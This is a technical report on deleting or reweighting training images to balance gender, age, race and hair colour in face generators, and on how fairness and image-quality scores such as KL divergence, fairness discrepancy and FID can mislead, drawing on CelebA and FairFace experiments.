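# Removing training images to balance gender, age, skin tone and hair colour in image generators: effects on fairness and image quality

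## How training data shapes the people an image generator produces

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures after training on a large collection of existing ones. If it is trained on photographs of faces, it produces faces of people who do not exist, and the mix of people in its output tends to follow the mix in the photographs. For example, a training set with two women for every man leads to roughly the same ratio in the output. One remedy is to delete images of over-represented groups before training. This report calls that pruning, although in machine learning the word often means cutting down the model itself. With fewer examples to learn from, the generator may produce worse or less varied pictures.

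People who are scarce in the training photographs are the most likely to disappear from the generated images. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found that a common setting, which makes images cleaner but less varied, reduced the share of Black faces in one generator's output from 4 percent to zero. People use such generators to make artwork, illustrations and synthetic data for training other systems, so the skew spreads to those uses too. In *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey of systems that draw pictures from written prompts, Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) cite user studies in which skewed images changed people's beliefs about real groups. They also cite an audit in which the images came within 5 percent of actual US workforce figures for only 8 of 43 occupations.

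### What a generator learns

A generator learns to approximate its training distribution, meaning which kinds of picture occur in the training set and how often. Training repeatedly draws images from the set at random and adjusts the model to fit them. Each image counts equally, so if 67 percent of the images show women, images of women make up 67 percent of what the model is trained to fit. A model that produced equal numbers of women and men would fit this dataset worse than one that matched its proportions.

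Briq, Kamp and colleagues (2026) report this pattern in *Exploring and Exploiting Stability in Latent Flow Matching*. Their face dataset was 67 percent female and 33 percent male, and so was the output of the model they trained on all of it. These figures describe perceived gender, which a classifier or an annotator judged from appearance without asking the person.

The mix of people in a generator's output does not always match its training data. Smith and colleagues describe a text-to-image system that drew women in about 10 percent of its pictures of engineers, although women made up 25 percent of the engineers in the training data, an effect they call amplification. But for face generators that take no prompt, Maluleke and colleagues found that the racial mix of the output was statistically close to that of the training data, as long as the setting that reduces variety was off. It is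 reasonable to assume by default that the output will roughly match the data, and this is why removing training images can be expected to change the output.

### Three families of model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as generated or taken from the training set. Each improves in response to the other. GANs are prone to mode dropping, in which some kinds of image in the training set never appear in the output, and this could exclude a small demographic group entirely.

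A diffusion model learns to remove random noise that has been added to its training images in varying amounts. To generate a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise gradually over many steps.

Flow matching also turns noise into an image, but the starting noise fully determines the path, and the process often takes fewer steps. Training picks a random noise sample x₀ and a training image x₁ and draws a straight line between them, x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁, with t running from 0 to 1. The network learns to predict the velocity along that line, x₁ − x₀, by reducing its squared error. Many lines can pass near the same point, so the best prediction there is an average of their velocities. For a finite dataset, this average has an exact formula. A network that reproduced it perfectly would return only training images, each with equal probability, so 67 percent of its starting points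 would lead to a woman. Real networks can produce new faces because they approximate the formula smoothly.

"Latent" in latent flow matching means that the model works on compressed images. An autoencoder uses one network to shrink an image to a small array of numbers and another to rebuild the image from it. Briq and colleagues compress a 256 × 256 colour image from 196,608 numbers to 4,096. Many diffusion models also work on compressed images. Smith and colleagues argue that the compression is itself a source of bias, because an autoencoder keeps what is common in its training data and may discard details of rarer skin tones or facial structures, which no later step can restore. They give no measurements to support this. If they are right, balancing the generator's data but not the autoencoder's would fix only part of the problem.

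### The face datasets

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2014) introduced CelebA, a set of 202,599 internet photographs of about 10,000 celebrities. A labelling company marked each picture for 40 yes-or-no attributes, including "Male", "Young" and "Blond Hair". According to a description quoted in *Fairness GAN* (2018), the labellers were 50 paid people aged 20 to 30, recruited in mainland China, so the "Young" label reflects what people in their twenties consider young.

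By those labels, about 58 percent of the images show women and about 77 percent show young people (*Illumination and Shadows in Head Rotation*, 2023). The women also tend to look younger than the men. In a random sample of 1,500 CelebA images, *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) found 73 percent of the women in the 20–29 age band, compared with 36 percent of the men. These ages are also perceived, since a classifier estimated them. Hair colour is even more strongly associated with gender. In a face dataset that carries CelebA's labels, *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) finds that women make up 94 percent of the blond images and 15 percent of the grey-haired ones. Among CelebA's men, *GANiry* (2021) counts 25,156 images with black hair and 1,749 with blond.

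*Attention IoU* (2025) describes CelebA-HQ as a subset of 30,000 CelebA images at a resolution of 1024 × 1024. Briq and colleagues trained on 28,000 of them. Their figure of 67 percent women is well above the 58 percent for CelebA. Part of the gap may come from the labels, since they used a vision-language model to judge gender, while CelebA's figure comes from human labellers.

FFHQ contains 70,000 high-resolution faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. Its makers wanted broad variation in age, ethnicity and background, according to *Beauty is in the ELBO of the Beholder* (2026). But crowd workers recruited by Maluleke and colleagues labelled a random 1,000 of its images as 69 percent white, 4 percent Black and 27 percent neither. The figure for Black faces is rough because it represents only about 40 images.

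Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019), in *FairFace*, found that most existing face datasets were heavily white, though usually between 40 and 60 percent male. To build a more balanced dataset, also called FairFace, they collected 108,501 faces in seven race groups, mostly from Flickr. They adjusted how many images they took from each country as they went, to keep white faces from dominating. The dataset is roughly balanced by race but much less balanced by age. AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition*, count 16,527 white and 9,216 Middle Eastern faces among the 86,744 in the training portion, but only 3,621 faces of people aged 60 or over.

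### Ways to change the mix

Deletion is the simplest option and the only one that shrinks the dataset. Reweighting makes some images count for more in the training loss, the error score that training reduces. With a 67/33 split between women and men, each picture of a man would count about twice as much as each picture of a woman. Oversampling has a similar effect by showing the model the pictures of men about twice as often. Neither method adds new male faces, and heavy repetition carries some risk that the model memorises the repeated pictures.

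New photographs would avoid that problem, if someone can find them. A cheaper option is a balanced reference dataset, a small representative set used during training to correct for the bias in a larger one.

The last option leaves the training data unchanged and steers the finished model. Smith and colleagues describe systems that add demographic words to the user's prompt, lightly retrain the model towards a target mix, correct the numerical encoding of the prompt, or adjust the image as it is generated. They regard prompt changes as a superficial fix and note that adjusting the image slows generation considerably. The methods that work on text can't be used with a generator that takes no prompt. But they also warn that retraining a large model from scratch often costs too much, and that curating the data may by itself make the model less general.

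All of these methods need a target mix of groups. The pruning experiments usually use equal shares, but the target can also match a real population. Smith and colleagues complain that researchers rarely justify their choice.

### What balancing costs in images

The 28,000 training images of CelebA-HQ are split 67/33 by gender, with 18,760 of women and 9,240 of men. Balancing them by deletion alone leaves at most 18,480 images, all 9,240 of men and an equal number of women. This removes about 9,500 images, a pruning fraction (the share of the training set removed) of 0.34. CelebA is less skewed, so balancing it removes a smaller share. *CAT* (2022) reports 94,509 images of women and 68,261 of men in CelebA's training portion, and balancing them keeps 136,522 of 162,770, or 84 percent.

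Balancing hair colour removes more images. *Semi Few-Shot Attribute Translation* (2019) uses a subset of CelebA balanced across blond, black, brown and grey hair, which contains 32,502 of the dataset's 202,599 images.

The real trouble starts with combinations. To balance several attributes together, an experimenter sorts the images into cells, one for each combination of values, and keeps the same number from every cell. The number of cells is the product of the numbers of values, and the rarest cell sets the limit for all the others:

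images left = number of cells × size of the rarest cell

Gender and blond hair divide CelebA's training images into four groups. *ExMap* (2024) gives their sizes: 71,629 women who are not blond, 66,874 men who are not blond, 22,880 blond women and 1,387 blond men. Balancing these two yes-or-no attributes by deletion would leave 1,387 images in each group, or 5,548 in total, and remove almost 97 percent of the training images.

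Balancing gender and hair colour separately keeps up to 48,534 images, nearly nine times as many as balancing them in combination. Reaching that total requires keeping every blond person, along with 22,880 men and only 1,387 women who are not blond. The set is then half women and half blond, but 94 percent of the blond people are women and 94 percent of the others are men. A generator trained on it would learn hair colour as a near-perfect marker of gender.

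Balancing one attribute alone can skew others or leave them uneven. Randomly deleting non-blond images from CelebA until blond and non-blond images were equal in number would raise the share of women from 58 to 73 percent. *CAT* points out that balancing only gender leaves other attributes unevenly spread between the sexes. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) finds that women are younger and have longer hair than men in both CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, and that hair length correlates with skin colour even within one gender.

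FairFace is a favourable example for balancing three attributes, since its makers had already worked on the race balance. AlDahoul and colleagues sort its training images by seven races, two genders and five age bands, which gives 7 × 2 × 5 = 70 groups. They report counts only for each attribute separately, but these still limit how large the smallest group can be. The 3,621 people aged 60 or over are split among 14 groups, so the smallest of those can hold at most 258 images.

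| Balanced over | Cells | Rarest cell | Images left of 86,744 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 2 | 40,758 | 81,516 (94%) |
| Race | 7 | 9,216 | 64,512 (74%) |
| Age band | 5 | 3,621 | 18,105 (21%) |
| All three | 70 | at most 258 | at most 18,060 (21%) |

The last row assumes that older people divide evenly by race and gender, which is unlikely. If the three attributes were independent, the rarest combination would be Middle Eastern women aged 60 or over, with about 180 images, and the balanced set would have about 12,600 images, under 15 percent of the original.

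Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations to balance. CelebA's 40 labels allow about a trillion combinations, but *From A Glance to "Gotcha"* (2020) finds only 115,114 of them in the data, the most common on 358 images. Most combinations therefore have no images, so deleting images could not equalise them. Kärkkäinen and Joo accept that complete balance is "infeasible" for photographs collected outside a laboratory.

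Label-aware balancing keeps equal numbers of images for each value of a named attribute. It is practical for one attribute and sometimes for two or three, and it needs a label on every image. Balanced clustering has neither limitation. It groups images by visual similarity, without labels, and keeps equal numbers from each group as far as group sizes allow. However, the experimenter does not decide which attributes the groups follow.

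## How balance and image quality are measured, and how the measures mislead

To measure the effect of pruning, an experimenter generates a few thousand images from each trained model and runs two programs on them. An attribute classifier labels each face, and the experimenter computes a balance score from the share of faces given each label. A second network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise its content. Comparing these with the features of real photographs gives a score for image quality. The error in either score can be as large as the effect of pruning.

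### Scores for balance

KL to uniform measures how far the generated shares are from equal shares. For an attribute with K possible values,

KL to uniform = Σ p(v) · ln(K · p(v))

where p(v) is the share of generated images with value v and the sum runs over all K values. The score is zero when the shares are equal and reaches its maximum, ln K, when every image has the same value. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. A generator that produces 67 percent women and 33 percent men scores 0.67 × ln 1.34 + 0.33 × ln 0.66, or about 0.059 nats.

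Choi, Grover and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, introduced fairness discrepancy. It averages a classifier's predictions over images with the desired mix, does the same for the generated images, and takes the distance between the two averages:

fairness discrepancy = ‖average prediction on target images − average prediction on generated images‖

With a 50/50 target, a 67/33 generator scores √(0.17² + 0.17²), or 0.24. Some published values seem to include only one of the two shares, which would give 0.17. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.178 for an unmodified diffusion model against a 50/50 target, and 0.478 against a target of 20 percent women. The target moved by 30 percentage points and the score rose by 0.3, as it would if only one share were counted. Counting both, as the paper's formula does, would raise it by 0.42.

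| Women / men | KL to uniform (nats) | Fairness discrepancy, both shares | One share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100/0 | 0.693 | 0.707 | 0.50 |
| 67/33 | 0.059 | 0.240 | 0.17 |
| 59/41 | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.09 |
| 55/45 | 0.005 | 0.071 | 0.05 |
| 50/50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

KL grows roughly with the square of the imbalance, so it makes improvements look larger. Reducing the share of women from 67 to 59 percent cuts KL by 72 percent but removes only about half of their excess over an even split. Converting a KL score back into shares before judging it is safer. KL scores also aren't comparable between attributes with different numbers of values, because the maximum is 0.69 nats for two values and 1.95 for seven.

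Scoring each attribute separately can miss a skew in how they combine. In the CelebA subset described earlier, half the people are women, half are blond and almost all the blond people are women. A generator that copied this subset would score zero on gender and zero on hair colour, but 0.47 nats over the four combinations. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, tested eight text-to-image models and found that young Black women made up 1.3 percent of the faces on average, a quarter of what an unbiased generator would produce. They note that audits of one attribute at a time miss this.

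Chance matters less. With K categories and N images, a perfectly balanced generator scores about (K − 1)/(2N) on average. For gender that is 0.005 nats with 100 images, as much as a true 55/45 split, but only about 0.0001 with the 4,000 images that Briq and colleagues generate for each CelebA-HQ model. This estimate covers only the chance variation in drawing images from one trained model. A second training run on the same data could also give a somewhat different split.

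### Mistakes by the attribute classifier

Suppose a generator makes equal numbers of women and men, and the classifier is right on 98 percent of the women and 88 percent of the men. Out of every 100 images, it labels 49 of the 50 women as women, but also 6 of the 50 men. The measured split is therefore 55 women to 45 men, and the balanced generator gets a KL of 0.005 nats instead of 0.

With the same classifier, a generator that made 44 percent women and 56 percent men would measure as 50/50. It would get a perfect score, higher than the score of the generator that was actually balanced.

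Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, measured how large such errors are. They had crowd workers label about 9,000 faces generated by a StyleGAN2 model trained on CelebA-HQ, and 64.2 percent were labelled as women. Their best gender classifier, with an average accuracy of about 97 percent, estimated 61.0 percent. A weaker one, which was right on 80 percent of women and 92 percent of men, estimated 53.2 percent, making a clearly skewed generator look almost balanced. The KL divergence from an even split is 0.041 nats using the crowd workers' labels, 0.024 using the better classifier and 0.002 using the weaker one.

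They argue that this casts doubt on earlier results, since some published gains in fairness were between 0.3 and 2.4 percent, while the smallest relative error they found for their GANs was about 5 percent. This may be too harsh, because when one classifier scores both models, much of its error cancels in the comparison, which makes the differences much more reliable than the absolute numbers. In the worked example, a true fall from 67 to 50 percent women would measure as a fall from 69.6 to 55 percent, which is in the right direction but 14 percent too small.

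If the classifier's accuracy on each group is known, the error can be undone. Teo and colleagues call their method CLEAM, and its central formula is

true share of women = (measured share − error rate on men) / (accuracy on women − error rate on men)

In the example, the corrected estimate is (0.55 − 0.12) / (0.98 − 0.12) = 0.5, which is right. For StyleGAN2, the correction raised the better classifier's estimate from 61.0 to 63.8 percent and the weaker one's from 53.2 to 63.6 percent. Both corrected estimates are within a percentage point of the hand count.

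*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the same correction for language models that grade other models, and traces it to Rogan and Gladen in 1978. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the classifier is weak. Dividing by 0.86, as in the example, enlarges any random error by about 16 percent. With a weaker classifier, a denominator of 0.2 would enlarge it fivefold.

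A harder problem is that the accuracies have to hold for the images being measured. Teo and colleagues measured them on real photographs and found that they were close to the values for generated ones. But a model trained on pruned data might draw men less clearly than one trained on everything, and then a single pair of accuracies would not suit both. *Bias and Uncertainty* describes an alternative, PPI++, that avoids this assumption by having people label a small sample from each model:

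estimate = human-labelled share in the sample + λ · (classifier's share over all images − classifier's share in the sample)

The number λ sets how much weight the classifier's predictions get, and it is chosen to keep random error low. Each model tested needs new hand labels, but a few hundred per model seems manageable for a pruning experiment with two or three models.

CLEAM handles only attributes with two values. Hair colour, age and skin tone have more, and each value can be mistaken for several others. For the similar problem of estimating which groups appear in search rankings, *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (2025) found that counting predicted labels did consistently worse than KDEy, which estimates each group's share from the full distribution of classifier scores. The result may not carry over unchanged to faces, but counting predicted labels is also the usual practice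 for generated images.

An easier precaution is to run the same classifier on real images. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) compares its classifier's counts for generated faces with those for a validation set. In the worked example, the classifier would also measure a balanced set of real photographs as 55/45, so the balanced generator would match it. Fairness discrepancy, as Choi and colleagues defined it, has the same protection because the classifier also labels the target images. Parihar and colleagues lose that protection by replacing the classifier's average over the target images with exactly equal shares.

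A classifier's accuracy also varies by attribute. Wei and colleagues tested the classifier released with the FairFace dataset on real photographs and found it was right 97 percent of the time for gender, 90 percent for race and 73 percent for age. Most of its age errors were off by one age band. They then merged Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into one group because both the classifier and 19 human raters often confused them.

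They also tested the classifier on generated faces, taking the correct labels from prompts such as "a young Asian female". *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) took a similar approach with 1,832 faces and found that three classifiers agreed closely on race. These checks are useful, but a generator that ignores its prompt makes the classifier look less accurate than it is, while one that responds with a stereotype makes it look more accurate, because stereotyped faces are easy to label. Classifiers can also agree closely while making the same mistakes.

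Even a faultless classifier would measure only perceived gender, which is the only gender a generated person has. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) argues that predicted labels can validly measure disparities between people seen as women and people seen as men, but that they harm transgender and nonbinary people and probably miss discrimination against nonbinary people. A score with only two gender categories has the same limitation, since a generator that never produced an androgynous face could still get a KL of zero.

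### Scores for image quality and variety

The usual quality score is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance. A network called Inception, trained to classify everyday photographs, turns each image into 2,048 features. FID summarises the real images by their average features μᵣ and a covariance matrix Σᵣ, which records how the features vary and how they vary together. It does the same for the generated images, with μ₉ and Σ₉, and computes

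FID = ‖μᵣ − μ₉‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ₉ − 2(ΣᵣΣ₉)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the two averages plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations.

The same formula works with features from other networks. Briq and colleagues also report FD_CLIP, which uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, because Inception was trained on ImageNet and that could bias the score. The two scores are on different scales, and their models trained on all of CelebA-HQ score about 24 on FID and about 5 on FD_CLIP. FD_CLIP is not fully independent of the pruning, though, since their clustering method also uses CLIP features to choose which images to keep.

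Precision and recall separate two faults that FID combines into one score. The method draws a ball around each real image in feature space, reaching to that image's k-th nearest real neighbour, where k is often 3. It then does the same for the generated images.

precision = share of generated images that fall inside at least one real image's ball

recall = share of real images that fall inside at least one generated image's ball

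Blurry or distorted faces lower precision, and leaving out some kinds of face lowers recall. In pruning experiments on CelebA-HQ, Briq and colleagues saw a slight trade-off between precision and recall that FID alone did not show. Neither precision nor recall penalises copying, so a model that returned its training photographs unchanged would have perfect precision if those photographs were the comparison set.

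The Vendi score measures variety without any real images. It starts from a table of similarities between all pairs of n generated images, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. With λ₁, λ₂ and so on as the eigenvalues of that table divided by n,

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score can be read as the effective number of different images in a set. For n images, it is 1 if they are all identical and n if no two have anything in common. Balance alone raises the score a little. If a set contains only two distinct faces, with nothing in common, the score is 1.89 when they are split 67 to 33 percent and 2 when they are split evenly. Distorted images can also raise the score because they differ from all the others, so it should be reported alongside a fidelity measure.

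### The real images behind an FID score

A generator gets a better (lower) FID by matching its comparison set, including that set's skew. For example, if women average +1 and men −1 on a single feature, with a variance of 1 within each group, a set of 67% women and 33% men has an average of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 1.373. A 50/50 set has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.414. A flawless generator that produces equal numbers of women and men would score 0.34² + 0.041², or about 0.12, against the 67/33 set and zero against the balanced one.

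| Generator | FID against 67/33 set | FID against 50/50 set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flawless, 67/33 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Flawless, 50/50 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 67/33, every man has the same face | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| 50/50, spread inside each group cut by 61 percent | 0.21 | 0.12 |

Computing FID against the original, skewed photographs penalises a model trained on balanced data for generating balanced images. If FID stays level, either the images improved enough to offset the penalty or gender has little effect on the features FID compares.

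For this reason, Choi and colleagues computed FID against a balanced version of CelebA, and Parihar and colleagues used sets balanced for whichever attribute they were testing. The choice of reference set changes FID a lot. In Parihar and colleagues' study, the same unmodified generator had an FID of 54.59 against a gender-balanced set, 60.01 against a race-balanced set and 75.21 against a set balanced for eyeglasses.

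When the comparison set is balanced, an improvement in the mix can hide a loss of quality. In the last row of the table, a generator that has lost 61 percent of the spread inside each group scores the same as one whose only fault is the 67/33 split. *Balancing Act* reports a real example, in which a method that edits the model's internal features had the best gender results on both measures, with a fairness discrepancy of 0.001 and an FID of 37.40, against 0.049 and 50.27 for the paper's own method. But its pictures had visible artefacts, and some had collapsed. The researchers were judging a competing method by eye, so a blind comparison would have been better evidence, but FID plainly failed to reflect a problem they could see.

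Reporting both versions, along with precision and recall, is most informative. A balanced set can also be small, since people usually have to build it by deleting images, and it is balanced only for the attributes its makers chose.

### Lost variety, and scores from different papers

FID uses only averages and covariances over the whole set, so the smaller a group is, the less it affects the score. In the third row of the table, every man has the same face, yet the score against the skewed set is 0.02, much better than the flawless balanced generator's 0.12. Recall has a similar weakness. If Black faces make up 4 percent of the comparison set, a generator that produces none loses at most four percentage points of recall.

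Choi and colleagues note that their own method, which reweights images instead of deleting them, makes the groups more balanced but reduces variation in other features, because the additional minority-group faces all come from a small number of photographs. Deleting images by gender label removes them only from the majority group, so that group is most at risk of losing variety. Methods that choose images by visual similarity can remove them from either group. In both cases, the sensible check is to compute quality scores separately for women and men, with enough images of each.

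Choi and colleagues also suspect that FID may give better scores to models trained on larger datasets with little bias correction, even when the comparison set is balanced.

FID values from different papers can't be compared, because papers use different comparison sets, image resolutions, resizing methods and numbers of generated images. Only differences within a paper, under one protocol, are very informative. Small samples raise FID because the covariance matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries to estimate, so even two samples from the same source would not score zero. Parihar and colleagues report an FID of 54.59 for an unmodified diffusion model on CelebA-HQ, using 10,000 generated images and a gender-balanced comparison set. Briq and colleagues report 24.24 for their unpruned model on the same dataset, using 4,000 generated images, but this doesn't show that their model generates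 better faces.

### The choice of target

The usual target is an equal share for each group. This requires no population figures, keeps small groups visible, and suits synthetic data for training other systems, where each group needs enough examples. But the size of each share depends on the list of categories. With seven race groups, each gets 14 percent. Wei and colleagues use four categories, combining East and Southeast Asian faces and putting Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern faces into "Others", so the three groups in "Others" would share 25 percent. For hair colour, equal shares would mean as many red-haired people as black-haired ones, which is not the case in any country.

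Population shares avoid that oddity. Wei and colleagues compare their generated faces with the world population, and *FairT2I* (2025) uses employment statistics for prompts such as "a photo of a CEO". *FairT2I* argues that models exaggerate stereotypes beyond the real figures, so matching those figures would already be an improvement. But it would also preserve any inequality in the figures. Researchers must also choose which population to use as the reference. The choice matters little for gender, because the world's population is close to 50/50, but a great deal for race and age.

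Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, let the user choose the target shares for a text-to-image system. The user can ask for equal shares, shares based on national or global statistics, or any other mix. A language model looks up the statistics and gives sources and a confidence rating. If it finds nothing reliable, the system uses equal shares of six skin-tone types. They score the result by the sum of squared differences from the declared shares, which is the square of the fairness discrepancy. They argue that the target should be open to inspection because people reasonably disagree about what is fair, but they accept that a user can declare a biased target. They also warn that race labels and skin tone do not correspond one to one, so meeting a target for race labels does not guarantee any particular mix of skin tones.

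Smith and colleagues add a separate goal, equal quality, which requires a generator to draw every group equally well. A generator that produces equal numbers of men and women can still fail this test if the men are blurrier than the women. They also complain that most studies measure the distance to a target without saying how close is close enough. A tolerance of five percentage points around 50/50 would correspond to a KL of about 0.005 nats, but the classifier errors in the worked example would make even a perfectly balanced generator appear to be off by that much.

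An experimenter can delete images to aim for any of these targets, but changing the target later requires retraining the model. Deletion can also remove much of the training data. Parihar and colleagues steered an already trained model towards 20 percent women and 80 percent men. To reach that mix by pruning the 28,000 training images of CelebA-HQ, an experimenter would keep all 9,240 men and only 2,310 women, deleting 59 percent of the images.

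## Training on a small balanced set alone or reweighting the full set: the 2020 CelebA study

An experimenter with a large skewed set of faces and a small balanced one can avoid the skew by training on the small set alone. This is the most extreme form of pruning, because it deletes the whole large set. Training on both sets together keeps all the images but also most of the skew. Choi and colleagues described this trade-off in 2020 and proposed keeping the large set but making each image in it count as much as it would in a balanced set. According to *Equalized Generative Treatment* (Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec, 2026), other researchers have since widely adopted and extended this reweighting method.

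The method uses no labels for gender or any other attribute. It requires only a record of which set each image came from.

### From a density ratio to a weighted loss

Training reduces an average error. Let ℓ(x) be the error on image x, and let p_bias(x) and p_ref(x) be how often x occurs in the skewed and balanced populations. The aim is a low average error over the balanced population, but most of the available images come from the skewed one. Multiplying and dividing by p_bias(x) turns one average into the other:

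Σ p_ref(x) · ℓ(x) = Σ p_bias(x) · [p_ref(x) / p_bias(x)] · ℓ(x)

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w(x). An image that is five times as common in the balanced population as in the skewed one gets a weight of 5. Reweighting can't help with a kind of face that never occurs in the skewed set, because there is no image to weight.

Nobody can work out p_bias(x) and p_ref(x) directly for photographs, so Choi and colleagues estimate their ratio by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. Let c(x) be its estimate of the probability that x came from the balanced set, and let n_bias and n_ref be the numbers of images in the two sets. For an ideal classifier, the odds c(x) / (1 − c(x)) equal n_ref · p_ref(x) divided by n_bias · p_bias(x). Rearranging gives the weight:

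w(x) = (n_bias / n_ref) · c(x) / (1 − c(x))

Suppose the skewed set has 36,000 women and 4,000 men, and the balanced set has 5,000 of each. If gender is the only difference between the sets, an ideal classifier shown a man gives a probability of 5,000/9,000, or 0.556, that he came from the balanced set. The odds are 1.25, and multiplying them by the ratio of the set sizes, 40,000/10,000, gives a weight of 5. Dividing men's 50 percent share of the balanced set by their 10 percent share of the skewed set gives the same weight. For a woman, both methods give a weight of 0.556. With these weights, the 4,000 men and the 36,000 women in the skewed set each count as 20,000.

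The generator then trains on both sets together. Images from the balanced set have a weight of 1, and images from the skewed set have their estimated weight, raised to a power α:

loss = average of ℓ(x) over balanced images and w(x)^α · ℓ(x) over skewed images

Setting α to 1 applies the full correction, and setting it to 0 gives every image equal weight. With α at 0.5, an image of a man in the example would count three times as much as an image of a woman, instead of nine times. In a GAN, only the discriminator receives training images, so the weights apply to its loss and affect the generator indirectly. OpenAI later used weights of this kind for its image generator DALL·E 2.

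Pruning is the special case of reweighting in which every weight is either 0 or 1. Training on the balanced set alone gives the whole skewed set a weight of 0. An experimenter with gender labels could instead balance the skewed set by deleting eight of every nine women at random. A man would then count nine times as much as a woman on average, as with the importance weights, but the pruned set would keep less information. Survey statisticians measure this with an effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is 14,400 images for the reweighted set of 40,000 and 8,000 for the pruned one. The reweighted set's advantage comes entirely from its greater variety of women, because both sets contain the same 4,000 men.

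### The CelebA experiments

Choi and colleagues made skewed datasets from CelebA so they could check the results against its labels. One was 90 percent women, another was 80 percent women, and a third was skewed by both gender and black hair. They paired each with balanced reference datasets 10 to 100 percent as large. They trained BigGAN, a large GAN architecture, on images of 64 × 64 pixels.

Um and Suh (2023) later replicated the 90 percent setting in *A Fair Generative Model Using Le Cam Divergence* and reported a skewed set of 67,507 images. The table uses that figure to show what each choice of reference dataset means.

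| Reference dataset, relative to skewed set | Images in it | Women in both sets together | Pruning fraction if only the reference dataset is kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6,751 | 86% | 0.91 |
| 25% | 16,877 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 33,754 | 77% | 0.67 |
| 100% | 67,507 | 70% | 0.50 |

Choi and colleagues reported that training on the reference dataset alone "failed to give any recognizable samples", so they mainly compared reweighting with equal weighting, using all the images for both. In the 90 percent setting, reweighting reduced fairness discrepancy, the distance between the generated mix and the target mix, by 49.3 percent on average. The reduction was 23.9 percent in the 80 percent setting and 32.5 percent when both gender and hair were skewed.

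Cutting bias by 49.3 percent still leaves a good deal of it. A generator that produces 85 percent women would then produce about 68 percent, roughly the same as an unmodified model trained on CelebA-HQ.

The reweighted model's image quality was slightly lower than with equal weighting. The true loss may be larger than the difference in FID scores, because FID was measured against a balanced set of images, which improves the reweighted model's score for its more balanced mix.

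### What a replication found

Choi and colleagues show their FID results only as bar charts and give no scores for the models trained on the reference dataset alone. Um and Suh report FID as numbers and include scores for those models. They trained BigGAN in all three ways on the 90 percent setting, with reference datasets as small as 1 percent of the skewed set. They computed FID separately for men, the minority group, and measured the gender mix with a classifier that was about 98 percent accurate. The table shows their fairness discrepancies converted into the share of the larger gender group, where 50 percent is perfect balance.

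| Reference dataset | Everything, equal weights: FID for men / larger group | Reference dataset alone | Reweighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 12.00 / 85% | 23.81 / 57% | 20.68 / 55% |
| 10% | 12.73 / 89% | 32.31 / 58% | 25.74 / 57% |
| 5% | 13.54 / 90% | 40.07 / 58% | 30.15 / 59% |
| 2.5% | 13.79 / 90% | 67.70 / 61% | 30.40 / 67% |
| 1% | 15.89 / 91% | 92.34 / 82% | 31.49 / 74% |

With 16,877 balanced images, reference-only training roughly doubled the FID for men, a serious loss but not a total failure. Results got much worse as the set shrank. With about 675 images, the model also lost its gender balance, producing 82 percent of one gender despite training on equal numbers of women and men. The generator may have been repeating a few faces, or the images may have been too malformed to classify reliably by gender.

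Reweighting also did badly. At the 10 percent size, the reweighted model trained on 10,126 photographs of men, three times as many as the reference-only model and the same number as the equal-weights model. Yet its FID for men was 25.74, much closer to the reference-only model's score than to the equal-weights model's 12.73, so it lost much of the quality that keeping the data should have preserved.

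Reweighting improved the gender mix more here than in the original experiments, cutting the discrepancy by 81 percent at the 10 percent size, compared with the 49.3 percent average that Choi and colleagues reported. A difference in how strongly the weights were applied might explain this, since stronger weights would give both better balance and worse images, but nobody seems to have checked.

Um and Suh were testing a competitor to their own method, so they had less reason to tune it carefully. They averaged their own method's results over five training runs, but the error margins they report for the other methods are so small that they probably come from repeated sampling of one trained model. Still, the difference between 12.73 and 25.74 is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

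Their own method adds a second discriminator that sees only generated images and the reference dataset. The usual discriminator still trains on the skewed set with every image at full weight, so the large set still contributes to image quality while the small one corrects the mix. At the 10 percent size, this method generated 54 percent women, with an FID for men of 14.50. The weights themselves were therefore partly responsible for the image quality lost in making the 2020 method fairer.

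Deletion sometimes worked better on other face datasets. Um and Suh built a set of about 10,000 UTKFace images with a 9 to 1 ratio of white to non-white faces. Training only on a balanced set a quarter of that size produced an almost exactly even mix and a minority-group FID of 35.73. Reweighting had almost the same FID, 35.04, but left the larger group at about 63 percent. When they cut the balanced set to about 1,000 images, the FID from training on it alone rose to 83.51, while reweighting stayed at 36.43. The match at the larger size is weak evidence for deletion, because both scores are poor compared with 18.86 for equal weighting.

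### Why reweighting can come close to deletion

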